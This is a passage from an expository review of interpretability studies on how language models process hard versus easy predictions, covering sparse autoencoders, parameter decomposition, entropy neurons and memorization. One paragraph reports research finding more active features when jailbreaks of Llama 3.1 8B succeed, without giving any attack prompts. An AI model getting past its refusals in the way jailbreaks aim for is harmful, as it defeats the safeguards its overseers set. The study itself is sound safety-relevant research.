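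The link between sparse states and common words is an inference, because Jin and colleagues didn't check whether the dominant coordinates were outliers of this kind, or whether the model's predictions moved towards common words. Some of the dominant coordinates are probably outliers, since outliers are by definition among the largest coordinates on at least half of all inputs. But we don't know whether the outliers account for the difference between easy and hard questions.

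Some evidence counts against a simple fallback account. Liu and colleagues found that λ falls as coherent context accumulates, whereas Jin and colleagues found that longer contexts make the final state sparser. The two findings could be compatible if most of the added context was irrelevant to the question, but a simple fallback account would not have predicted this combination. Many of the hard questions also asked for a single letter, so there is little reason to expect a model that is unsure between options F and K to move towards "the".

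A model can also rely on common words without having outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had one outlier coordinate, and removing it did not affect the model's accuracy. Yet the model predicted only 667 different tokens and chose words like "the" and "and" far too often. Outliers became numerous only around step 3,000 to 4,000. In smaller Pythia models, the frequency direction that Liu and colleagues identified was mostly in place within a few hundred steps and fully in place within a few thousand. A default to common words can lie along a direction that involves many coordinates, so falling back on it need not make the vector sparse.

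Researchers could test the fallback explanation fairly easily by recalculating Top-k Energy on the same easy and hard questions without the outliers, and measuring λ at the same positions. If the explanation is right, most of the difference in sparsity should disappear, and λ should be higher on the hard questions. That result would still not rule out the weaker-evidence hypothesis, because only the strength of the context's contribution changed in the ten-coordinate example.

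## How many learned features hard inputs activate, and what is left unexplained

A single coordinate of an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) approximate the vector as a sum of learned directions called features, many of which are easier to interpret. Researchers can count how many features an input activates and measure how much of the vector the features fail to reproduce. If hard predictions involve more mechanisms, both numbers might be higher for them. There is some evidence that both rise on unusual text, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the model and how much from the SAE.

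### What an SAE counts

An SAE is a small network trained on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the matching directions to produce an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize

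‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive, with λ setting how heavily it counts.

The number of features an SAE uses to reproduce an activation vector, and the error it leaves, depend on its dictionary (the set of features it has learned) as well as on the vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 4). If the SAE has a feature pointing in exactly that direction, (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone reproduces the vector with a strength of 5. If it only has features along the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs both, with strengths of 3 and 4. If it only has (1, 0), it can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves a squared error of 16 out of a squared length of 25. In practice, the penalty would shrink these strengths slightly.

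Whether the number of active features can vary with difficulty also depends on the type of SAE. With the penalty above, the number can vary from token to token. A Top-K SAE keeps the k largest strengths for every token, so its count is the same for easy and hard tokens. Adaptive SAEs are designed to allow more features on text that seems more complex, so their higher counts on such text are not independent evidence about the model.

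### Tokens that SAEs reconstruct badly

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, an early study of reconstruction error on individual tokens, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 tokens of varied text. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by the same fixed number predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. Larger SAEs therefore had smaller errors overall, but mostly had their largest errors in the same contexts as smaller SAEs.

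A linear function of the whole activation vector explained roughly 80% to 95% of the variation in the size of the reconstruction error in most layers. The model's loss on a token was a much worse predictor, so the contexts with large errors are not simply the ones where the model predicts badly. This comparison favours the activation vector, because it has thousands of coordinates and the loss is one number. Loss and reconstruction error could still be related, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

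Engels and colleagues also left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct these more easily. The first few tokens tend to be hard to predict, so difficulty is probably high and reconstruction error low at the start of a text.

The researchers divided the SAE's error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation vector can predict, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. They think the linear part consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned yet, plus anything too spread out for a sparse code to capture. They think the nonlinear part comes mostly from mistakes the SAE itself introduces. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as SAEs grew, but the nonlinear part stayed almost constant, even on individual tokens. A better procedure for choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely affected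 the nonlinear part.

Both parts of the error affect the model's loss. When the researchers replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, the loss rose, and adding back either part of the error reduced it roughly in proportion to that part's size. So a large error on a hard token could mean that the SAE's dictionary is too small, that the model's state is spread over many directions, or that the SAE encoded the state badly. A larger dictionary would fix only the first of these problems.

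### More features on unusual text

More recent work has tried to make reconstruction worse by giving models unfamiliar text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue that atypical inputs activate more features, including more of the rare ones, and that SAEs reconstruct them less accurately.

To be sure that some text was new to a model, the researchers trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so that a typo couldn't change how a word was split into tokens. They trained SAEs on the same clean stories. They then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one close to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals.

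When every word contained a typo, a story activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 than the clean version did. The increase was close to linear in the share of words with typos. But Suresh and colleagues counted the *different* features activated across a whole story. If each of 100 characters of text activates ten features, the total could be anything from 10 (the same features every time) to 1,000 (no feature repeats). Typos make the letter sequences more varied, which could raise the total even if no single prediction involved more features.

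They also combined features and reconstruction error in an *energy score*:

energy(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i × log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the SAE's median error on its training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the fraction of training examples that activate it. Rarer features get more weight. With natural logarithms, the weight is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples, 2.2 for one active on 10%, and zero for one active on 50%.

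The table shows average scores for several kinds of text.

| Model | Text | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, layer 6 | Clean stories | 527.9 |
| | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| | Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Clean stories | 771.8 |
| | Stories with typos in 80% of words | 858.9 |

The order for the small model is plausible, with Shakespeare furthest from the training stories. The scores were also nearly identical across SAEs trained from different random starting points, although their individual features differ.

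If s is the median of the same error it divides, the first term is about 1 on typical training text, so nearly all of an average score of 528 must come from the features, even though dividing by s is supposed to put the two halves of the score on a similar scale. The score also adds up the strengths of features instead of counting them, so doubling the strength of one rare feature has the same effect as activating a second, equally rare one. We therefore can't tell from a high energy score whether an input activated more features, rarer ones or stronger ones.

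The energy score detects unfamiliar text well. It separated clean stories from stories with typos in 20% of the words with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the entropy of the model's predictions. With typos in 80% of the words, the AUC was above 0.99 for energy and 0.78 for entropy. Energy and entropy were almost unrelated at the lower typo rate (a correlation of 0.09) and only moderately related at the higher one (0.43). Energy seems to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an uncertain prediction.

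Suresh and colleagues compared feature counts with accuracy in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adding typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the model activated more features as they added more typos. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by up to about 10%.

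These results don't show that the additional features caused the wrong answers, since typos could cause both. The researchers call the features spurious because the clean questions don't activate them. But some might represent the misspelling or help the model identify the intended word.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Llama 3.1 8B had more active features at the last token of the prompt when a jailbreak succeeded than when it failed. Among the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones, although some gap is expected because the researchers chose these features for that correlation. A classifier that used only the number of additional features was right 68% of the time. Looking at one position avoids the problem of counting features over a whole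 text, but this isn't a comparison of hard and easy predictions. The model may assign its first word as high a probability when it is about to comply as when it is about to refuse.

Further training provides the best evidence that the energy score reflects something about the model, and not only the SAE. The researchers sorted stories with typos by energy and trained separate copies of the small GPT-2 on different groups. On new stories with typos, copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. The high-energy stories apparently contained more that the model had not yet learned. The benefit was minimal in Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos already.

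### More concentrated features on harder problems

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to the opposite for difficult mathematics. The researchers studied layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They either let the model reason or made it go straight to the solution, and trained a separate Top-K SAE for each condition. Both SAEs always activate 20 features per token, so the researchers looked at which features dominated.

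For each set of problems, they took the 100 highest activations among the 20 most active features. The table shows the share of these that belonged to the leading feature.

| Condition | Leading feature | Easy (40 problems) | Medium (60 problems) | Hard (503 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 4416 | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Without written reasoning | 10770 | 37% | 83% | 100% |

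The easy problems came from the AMC, a high-school competition, the medium ones from the harder AIME, and the hard ones from a collection of olympiad-level problems.

The unequal numbers of problems could produce this pattern on their own. Suppose the leading feature activates on two tokens per problem, whatever the difficulty, and always more strongly than any other feature. With 40 problems, it accounts for 80 of the top 100 activations, and other features account for the remaining 20. With 60 or 503 problems, it accounts for all 100. Its share rises from 80% to 100% even though it activates the same way on each problem.

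The activation strengths support this explanation. Feature 4416 had a strength of 75.2 on the easy problems, 72.8 on the medium ones and 73.9 on the hard ones. The mean strength of the 20 most active features was also almost the same at all three difficulty levels, at about 9 with written reasoning and 11.7 without. These comparisons suggest that difficulty had little effect on activation strength, but they average over all the tokens in a solution, as do several of the studies of depth.

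What the dominant features represent is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues describe feature 4416 as a monitor of the model's reasoning, partly because it is strongly active in phrases such as "Wait, let's see". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), gives reasons to be cautious about such labels. They selected features in the usual way, by choosing those that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, and then tried to show that these features responded to something simpler.

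Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidate features became active when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and reworded reasoning passages so that the passages no longer activated them. No feature met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself. If feature 4416 is similar, its activity on a hard problem may mainly reflect how often the model writes "Wait".

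### Counting parts of the weights

SAEs describe the results of a computation, whereas parameter decomposition tries to divide up the weights that carry it out. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a method of this kind called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they and their colleagues developed at the company Goodfire and elsewhere. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

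W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each component c responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes along one direction in its output, u_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

A separate network estimates how important each component is at each token, with a value g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing the component, partly or completely, should not change the model's output. To train this network, the researchers multiply every component by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1, and penalize any change in the output. They choose some masks at random and use an optimization procedure to find others that change the output most. Another penalty pushes the importance values down, so that the method identifies as few necessary components as possible.

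Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 components, but the decomposition used only 9,972. A token position needed 205 of these on average, or about 2%. Almost half of the 205 were in the last layer.

The next table shows how well the components reproduce the model. The last column gives the percentage of training compute the original model had used when its loss matched that of the reproduction.

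| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with nonzero importance, at full strength | 2.94 | 12% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small increase cancels the improvement from a large part of the training compute. The average increase of 0.13 nats with random masks could also include much larger increases on hard tokens. If 90% of tokens were unaffected, the loss on the other 10% would have risen by 1.3 nats on average. The paper reports averages over tokens and has no section or appendix on how the number of components or the accuracy of the decomposition varies with a token's loss.

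It does explain a few individual predictions in detail. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of components that could produce this prediction with everything else switched off, and found a set of six. Four carry information about the word "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" itself and make a pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

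This explanation fails a stricter test. If the components outside the six were unimportant, switching some of them partly back on wouldn't matter. But when the optimization procedure chose which ones to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six components can produce the word, but other parts of the network can override them.

The researchers' main explanation contains 150 components and had to withstand such attacks. With these components, the worst masks the procedure found lowered the probability only to 0.443. Even that explanation is incomplete, and the decomposition as a whole breaks down when the procedure searches for longer. The KL divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320 steps.

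A prediction can therefore seem to depend on 6 components or 150, based on whether the explanation has to include those that suppress alternative tokens. This matters when comparing how many components are used in easy and hard contexts. More alternatives are plausible in a hard context, so a method that finds only enough components to produce the chosen token could miss more of the relevant computation there.

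The paper gives component counts for four predictions under the stricter test. The fourth column shows the loss if the explained token came next.

| Context | Explained token | Probability | Loss (nats) | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | "her" | 0.586 | 0.53 | 150 |
| "< u , v" | ">" | 0.547 | 0.60 | 158 |
| "The prince lost" | "his" | 0.512 | 0.67 | 160 |
| "< u" | ">" | 0.119 | 2.13 | 162 |

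The model is much less confident that the bracket will close after "u" than after "v", yet the explanations for the two predictions are almost the same size. Their structure is also similar, except that the explanation for "u" lacks the attention components that bring in information from the additional tokens. Braun and colleagues suggest that the longer context gives the model stronger evidence that the text is mathematics. This is what the weaker-evidence hypothesis would predict, since mostly the same components produce the less confident answer.

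Two examples can't test the hypothesis, though, and these two are not an ideal comparison. The token that actually follows "u" is a comma, so the explanation is for a token that doesn't appear. The method also selects components that make the target token likely, so its explanations show what supports a token but don't reproduce the model's uncertainty. In the "princess" example, using the 150 components with their estimated importance values raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000. The number of components depends, too, on how strongly the researchers penalize large sets.

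### Diffuse computation or a missing feature

SAE feature counts have an ambiguity that these component counts partly avoid. When an SAE uses many features to describe a hard input, the model's state may combine many things, or the SAE may lack the one feature that would describe it. In the example at the start of this section, the SAE uses two features for the vector (3, 4) only because it has no feature for (0.6, 0.8). SAEs tend to learn common features before rare ones, so missing features are most likely on unusual inputs, which are often the hard ones.

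In the typo experiments, the extra active features could come from the SAEs or from the model. The SAEs for the small GPT-2 were trained only on clean stories, so nothing in their training would have taught them a feature for misspelled words. But the model wasn't trained on misspelled words either, and may have had no single direction for them. Training SAEs from other random starting points doesn't separate these explanations, because they all learn from the same clean text. A better test would be to train a new SAE on the same model's activations for stories with typos. If the extra features disappeared, the original SAE was probably the cause. If they remained, the model's own state would be a more likely cause.

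However, a diffuse state doesn't necessarily activate many features. Ma and colleagues prove that the penalty on feature strengths tends to remove information spread over many directions, even if the dictionary contains all the right features. When the features are at right angles, the penalty sets strengths below λ/2 to zero and reduces the rest by λ/2.

Suppose λ is 1 and an activation has a component of size 1 in one direction and components of size 0.1 in 100 others, which together make up half of its squared length. The SAE gives the large component a strength of 0.5 and the others zero, so only one feature is active. The reconstruction error is 1.25 out of a squared length of 2. The researchers prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs. Diffuse computation could therefore appear as a large error with a low feature count, but such an error could equally come from missing features or from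 the SAE's own mistakes.

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what the residual stream contains at one layer. The number of active features doesn't show how many heads and neurons produced the vector, and neither does the sparsity of a hidden state's raw coordinates.

VPD's component counts come closer, because they depend on how the output changes when researchers remove part of the network. They also seem less sensitive to dictionary size. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP layer, used more features as their dictionaries grew, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

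Researchers could already use the decomposed model to test whether hard and easy predictions use different numbers of important components. They could group its predictions by entropy, match the groups for word frequency and position, and compare the counts per token. They would also need to report how closely those components reproduce the model's output in each group, because a low count on hard tokens would mean little if the decomposition worked badly there.

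## Ablating neurons: rare words and uncertain predictions

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a prediction depends on part of a network. Researchers have used it on single neurons, mostly in the last MLP layer. Some looked for neurons that matter most when the next word is rare, and others for neurons that control how confident the model is. In both cases, a few neurons had a large effect, which we would not expect under the diffuse hypothesis.

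### Replacing a neuron's activation with its average

Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Researchers therefore often use *mean ablation*, which fixes the neuron at its average activation over some reference text. If neuron i has activation n_i in the current context, an average of m_i and an output vector w_i, ablating it changes the final residual vector x to

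x′ = x + (m_i − n_i) × w_i

The neuron's influence is the absolute change in loss, averaged over many tokens.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on average and 3 in some context, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "quartz". Ablating the neuron by setting its activation to the average then lowers that logit by 2. The table shows the effect when "quartz" is the next word, without the final normalization.

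| Probability of "quartz" | Probability after ablation | Loss | Loss after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 6.60 | 1.99 |

The neuron does the same thing in every row, but ablating it changes the loss about 32 times as much in the last row as in the first. This is because a small change in the target's logit changes the loss in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. Larger ablation effects on hard tokens therefore don't prove that a neuron does more on those tokens.

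### Rare-token neurons

Three papers from 2025 with Jing Liu as first author looked for neurons that matter especially for rare words. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) described these neurons first. *Distributed Specialization*, by the same team, examined them in more detail, and *No Clustering, No Routing* studied how they are organized. Each paper used 25,088 tokens of web text and ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models by their influence.

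| Paper | Tokens that counted as rare | Unusually influential neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Correctly spelled English words below the median frequency | 1.7% of the layer |
| *Distributed Specialization* | The bottom 15% by frequency, without the very rarest | About 1% of the layer |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Tokens below the median frequency | The top 15 to 20 |

For common tokens, influence fell with rank according to a power law:

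log(influence) ≈ β − κ × log(rank)

*No Clustering, No Routing* estimates κ at 1.84, which makes the tenth neuron about one-seventieth as influential as the first. For rare tokens, the top neurons were more influential than the power law predicts. The papers call this group a *plateau*. However, *Emergent Specialization* found that influence within the group falls about as steeply as the power law, but from a higher level. The plateau was absent early in training and grew gradually. Some of the influential neurons raised the probability of rare words, while others lowered it.

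*Emergent Specialization* and *Distributed Specialization* also tested whether these neurons work together. The neurons tended to be active at the same time, so their joint activity varied in fewer independent directions than that of random neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, capturing 95% of the variation took 72% as many directions as there were neurons, compared with 89% for a random group. But the pairwise correlations in *Emergent Specialization* were tiny, at most about 0.05. For the group that raises the probability of rare words, they were no higher than among random neurons in two of the five models.

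The two later papers describe the neurons as "spatially distributed". The order of neurons within a layer has no meaning, so this refers to whether neurons with similar activity form clusters. *No Clustering, No Routing* found no more clustering than among random neurons. *Distributed Specialization* used a different measure and found clustering scores roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as in random groups. The difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, but the scores were higher in all five, so these results only weakly support the claim that there are no clusters.

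The last test checked whether information about rare tokens reaches these neurons through special attention heads. In the layers before the last MLP, attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89 and were about equally concentrated. Removing the single most important head changed the neurons' activity by about 8%, compared with 7% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by more than 40%. Two of the papers report identical attention statistics, so the 0.89 is probably one result rather than two.

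A high correlation is not very surprising, because attention can differ only as far as the contexts before rare and common words differ.

### Extra mechanisms or diffuse ones

If the plateau reflects real specialization, it supports a small extra mechanism for rare words rather than the diffuse hypothesis. The diffuse hypothesis requires many components that each contribute a little, but a plateau means that influence is more concentrated in the top few neurons for rare tokens than for common ones. In *Emergent Specialization*, about 87% of the neurons had negligible influence on rare tokens. These papers use "distributed" to mean that the neurons don't form a separate module, so the term doesn't imply the diffuse hypothesis.

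This evidence covers only one layer of fairly old models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. The extra breadth could be in earlier layers, or in groups of neurons that can replace one another, so that ablating a single neuron would not reveal it.

Rarity is also an imperfect substitute for loss. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, had an average confidence of 0.68 for the rarest group of tokens and 0.88 for the most common. The model therefore still predicted many rare tokens with high confidence. *Distributed Specialization* also excluded the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, and these may include many of the hardest. None of the three papers sorts tokens by loss or entropy.

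### Entropy neurons

Neurons that adjust confidence are more relevant to uncertain predictions. Entropy neurons shrink all the logits by making the final residual vector longer. Stolfo and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

In GPT-2 Small, these neurons stood out because they had large output weights but hardly favoured any token over another. Almost all of their output went into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and the unembedding matrix maps those directions to nearly zero. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably have shrunk these neurons' weights if they did nothing useful.

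The final normalization divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalization multiplies the logits by 3/5. With three possible tokens, the result might be:

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before, if it comes next | Loss after |
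|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| "located" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.59 | 1.74 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5.09 | 3.24 |

The entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.62 nats, but the ranking stays the same. This change increases the loss slightly when "Paris" is right and reduces it much more when "Paris" is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues observed this kind of hedging in GPT-2 Small. After "Skin Peeling and Mes", the model gave "otherapy" a high probability, but the text continued differently. An entropy neuron was strongly active at that point and kept the loss from rising higher.

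To confirm the mechanism, they ablated neurons twice, once normally and once with the normalization's scaling factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made little difference to the effect on the loss for random neurons, but it removed most of the effect for some entropy neurons. Direct logit attribution usually treats this factor as fixed, so it can miss almost all of their effect.

Entropy neurons also act on easy predictions. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second copy by looking back at the first. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, but several entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. One of them, neuron 2378, lowered the model's confidence. Limiting it to its average activity from the first copy reduced entropy by up to another 70%. When they disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's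 activity dropped almost to its level in the first copy.

One neuron can have a large effect on how spread out a prediction is, so a distribution with many plausible tokens need not come from a computation with many parts. The same neurons also regulate confidence in both easy and hard contexts. These results fit the weaker-evidence hypothesis best. However, entropy neurons only adjust logits that the rest of the network has produced, so their effect doesn't explain why some contexts give the model stronger evidence than others.

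### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose "the" makes up 3% of all text and "quartz" one token in a million. Adding 0.1 times the log frequency to every logit raises the logit of "the" by about 1 relative to that of "quartz", which multiplies the odds of "the" against "quartz" by 2.8.

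In Pythia-410M, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the overall word frequencies (entropy and distance had a correlation of −0.63). Ablating token frequency neurons changed this distance. When the researchers held the logits fixed along the frequency direction, much of the neurons' effect on the loss disappeared.

One of these neurons unexpectedly made predictions less confident and closer to the overall word frequencies by suppressing common words. It had this effect because the model, on average, assigned common words even higher probabilities than their frequencies warranted.

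*Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers*, a forum post, traces how such a default can form during training. In a model about the size of GPT-2 Small, three coordinates of the residual stream came to encode overall word frequencies. The best vector the author found gave a loss of 7.73 nats against those frequencies, compared with 7.66 for a perfect match and 10.8 for a uniform guess. Neurons in the last MLP could push along the most important coordinate to signal certainty or uncertainty. That coordinate's role came from an unusually large random starting value for the word "the". The model had no built-in bias for each output token. Such a bias would have made storing frequencies in the residual stream less useful.

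These results support part of the fallback hypothesis. Like the outlier dimensions described earlier, they show that some models have mechanisms for defaulting to predictions based on word frequency, but not that models use them because they lack a better option.

Token frequency neurons might also explain the plateau. Suppose common words have a total probability of 0.99 in some context, including 0.30 for "the", and "quartz" has the remaining 0.01. If ablating a neuron lowers the logits of all common words by 1, the loss changes by 0.98 nats when "quartz" comes next but by only 0.02 when "the" does, because the logits of most words competing with "the" fall by the same amount. The neuron's activity is the same in both cases, but it would appear far more important for rare words in the ablation test.

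The three papers on rare words don't report how many of the plateau neurons are token frequency neurons or entropy neurons. If many are, the model doesn't use extra neurons for rare words, and the plateau shows only that the loss on rare words is more sensitive to neurons the model uses for every prediction. For the same reason, the plateau is not good evidence for the conclusion in *No Clustering, No Routing* that these neurons are largely inactive when the model processes common tokens.

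### Later tests of entropy neurons

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing each normalization's variable scaling factor with a constant. If entropy neurons work by changing that factor, they should stop working in these models.

In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without normalization, the same neurons still had large output weights, but ablating them had no measurable effect. That version's predictions were also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats compared with 2.86 in the original, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

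Entropy neurons seem to explain only part of this overconfidence. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had normalization, its entropy fell to that of the version without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. On text filtered to exclude unfamiliar tokens, removing normalization raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 nats, so GPT-2 models can predict text nearly as well without this way of regulating confidence.

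Entropy neurons can sometimes change which token the model ranks highest. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or say something else. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 had a small but statistically clear effect. It turned 2.5% of the "something else" answers into copies, compared with 0.3% for random neurons, and 0.4% of the answers from memory into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

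In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that entropy neurons don't explain why models become more or less confident after *post-training*, which includes instruction tuning. They used neurons' weights to identify the entropy neurons in Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training, and found largely the same ones in both versions, with similar properties.

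The comparison makes it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons. But the same neurons could become more or less active after post-training, and the researchers didn't measure their activity or ablate them. They also considered only neurons with large output weights. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B had relatively small output weights, so this filter may have missed the most important ones in the closely related Llama 3.1.

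### How models state their confidence

A model can also state in words how likely its answer is to be right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately, instead of reading off the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. Reading them off would make stated confidence depend on the same signals as the prediction. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated the main experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

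The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, and a request to rate its confidence. The model processes the line break right after the answer before it reaches the request. The researchers copied the activation at this line break from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects.

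To trace the path, they blocked attention between pairs of positions. With a short prompt, stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, mostly at layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final position, where the model gives its rating, from attending to the line break changed up to 21%, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the final position from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve the result when asked. Each block left most ratings unchanged, so there are probably other routes too.

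The stored evaluation contains more information than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. A probe on those activations could also predict whether the answer was correct. By contrast, changing activations at the position that produced the answer's first token had no clear effect on stated confidence.

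These experiments show that evidence about an answer's reliability can be stored after the answer and used separately from the probabilities that produced it. A study that examines only the position where the model makes a hard prediction could miss this evidence. However, the experiments concern confidence in whole answers and don't show how a model computes the entropy of a single prediction. The main ones also prevented the model from reasoning in writing before it answered.

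## Memorized text: easy predictions with their own mechanisms

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word, giving nearly every token a probability close to 1. These predictions are among the easiest a model makes, as measured by loss. But a token may be easy to predict either because the model has memorized the passage, such as a software licence, or because it has learned enough English to predict the token in a new sentence. If these two kinds of prediction use different mechanisms, sorting tokens by loss mixes them together in the easy group.

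### Several ways to reach a low loss

Researchers often count a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens of it and always picking the most likely next token, reproduces the following 32 exactly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides such passages into three kinds. *Recitation* covers text with many copies in the training data. *Reconstruction* covers text that follows a template, such as a counting sequence, so the model can work out how it continues. *Recollection* covers the rest, which the model saw only a few times in training. Legal and liturgical texts are common in this group.

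Recalling a fact differs from reciting memorized text because it doesn't depend on one wording. A model that has learned the capital of France can complete many differently worded sentences about it. Generalizing means applying a rule to a new case, which requires no stored copy of the answer.

A model may reproduce a text exactly without having memorized it, because general rules can be enough to predict it. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used an artificial language for which, unlike ordinary text, they could calculate the lowest loss possible from the rules alone. Its grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences of six tokens, all equally likely, so a model that knows only the grammar has a loss of ln(2 × 10⁶), or 14.5 nats, per sentence. A lower loss on training sentences must come from memorizing them.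 The smallest model's loss stayed close to this limit, while the largest model's loss fell below it on training sentences and rose on new ones.

Recollection may not be a separate mechanism. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into the 2024 categories using the attention patterns of Pythia models. The networks often confused the categories, and their lowest F1 score for any category was 64.7 out of 100. The lowest score rose to 89.0 with three categories: passages the model had not memorized, passages it could largely guess from the prompt, and all other memorized passages. Fewer categories are easier to tell apart, but this scheme also beat every four-category scheme after an adjustment for chance.

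### Early and late layers

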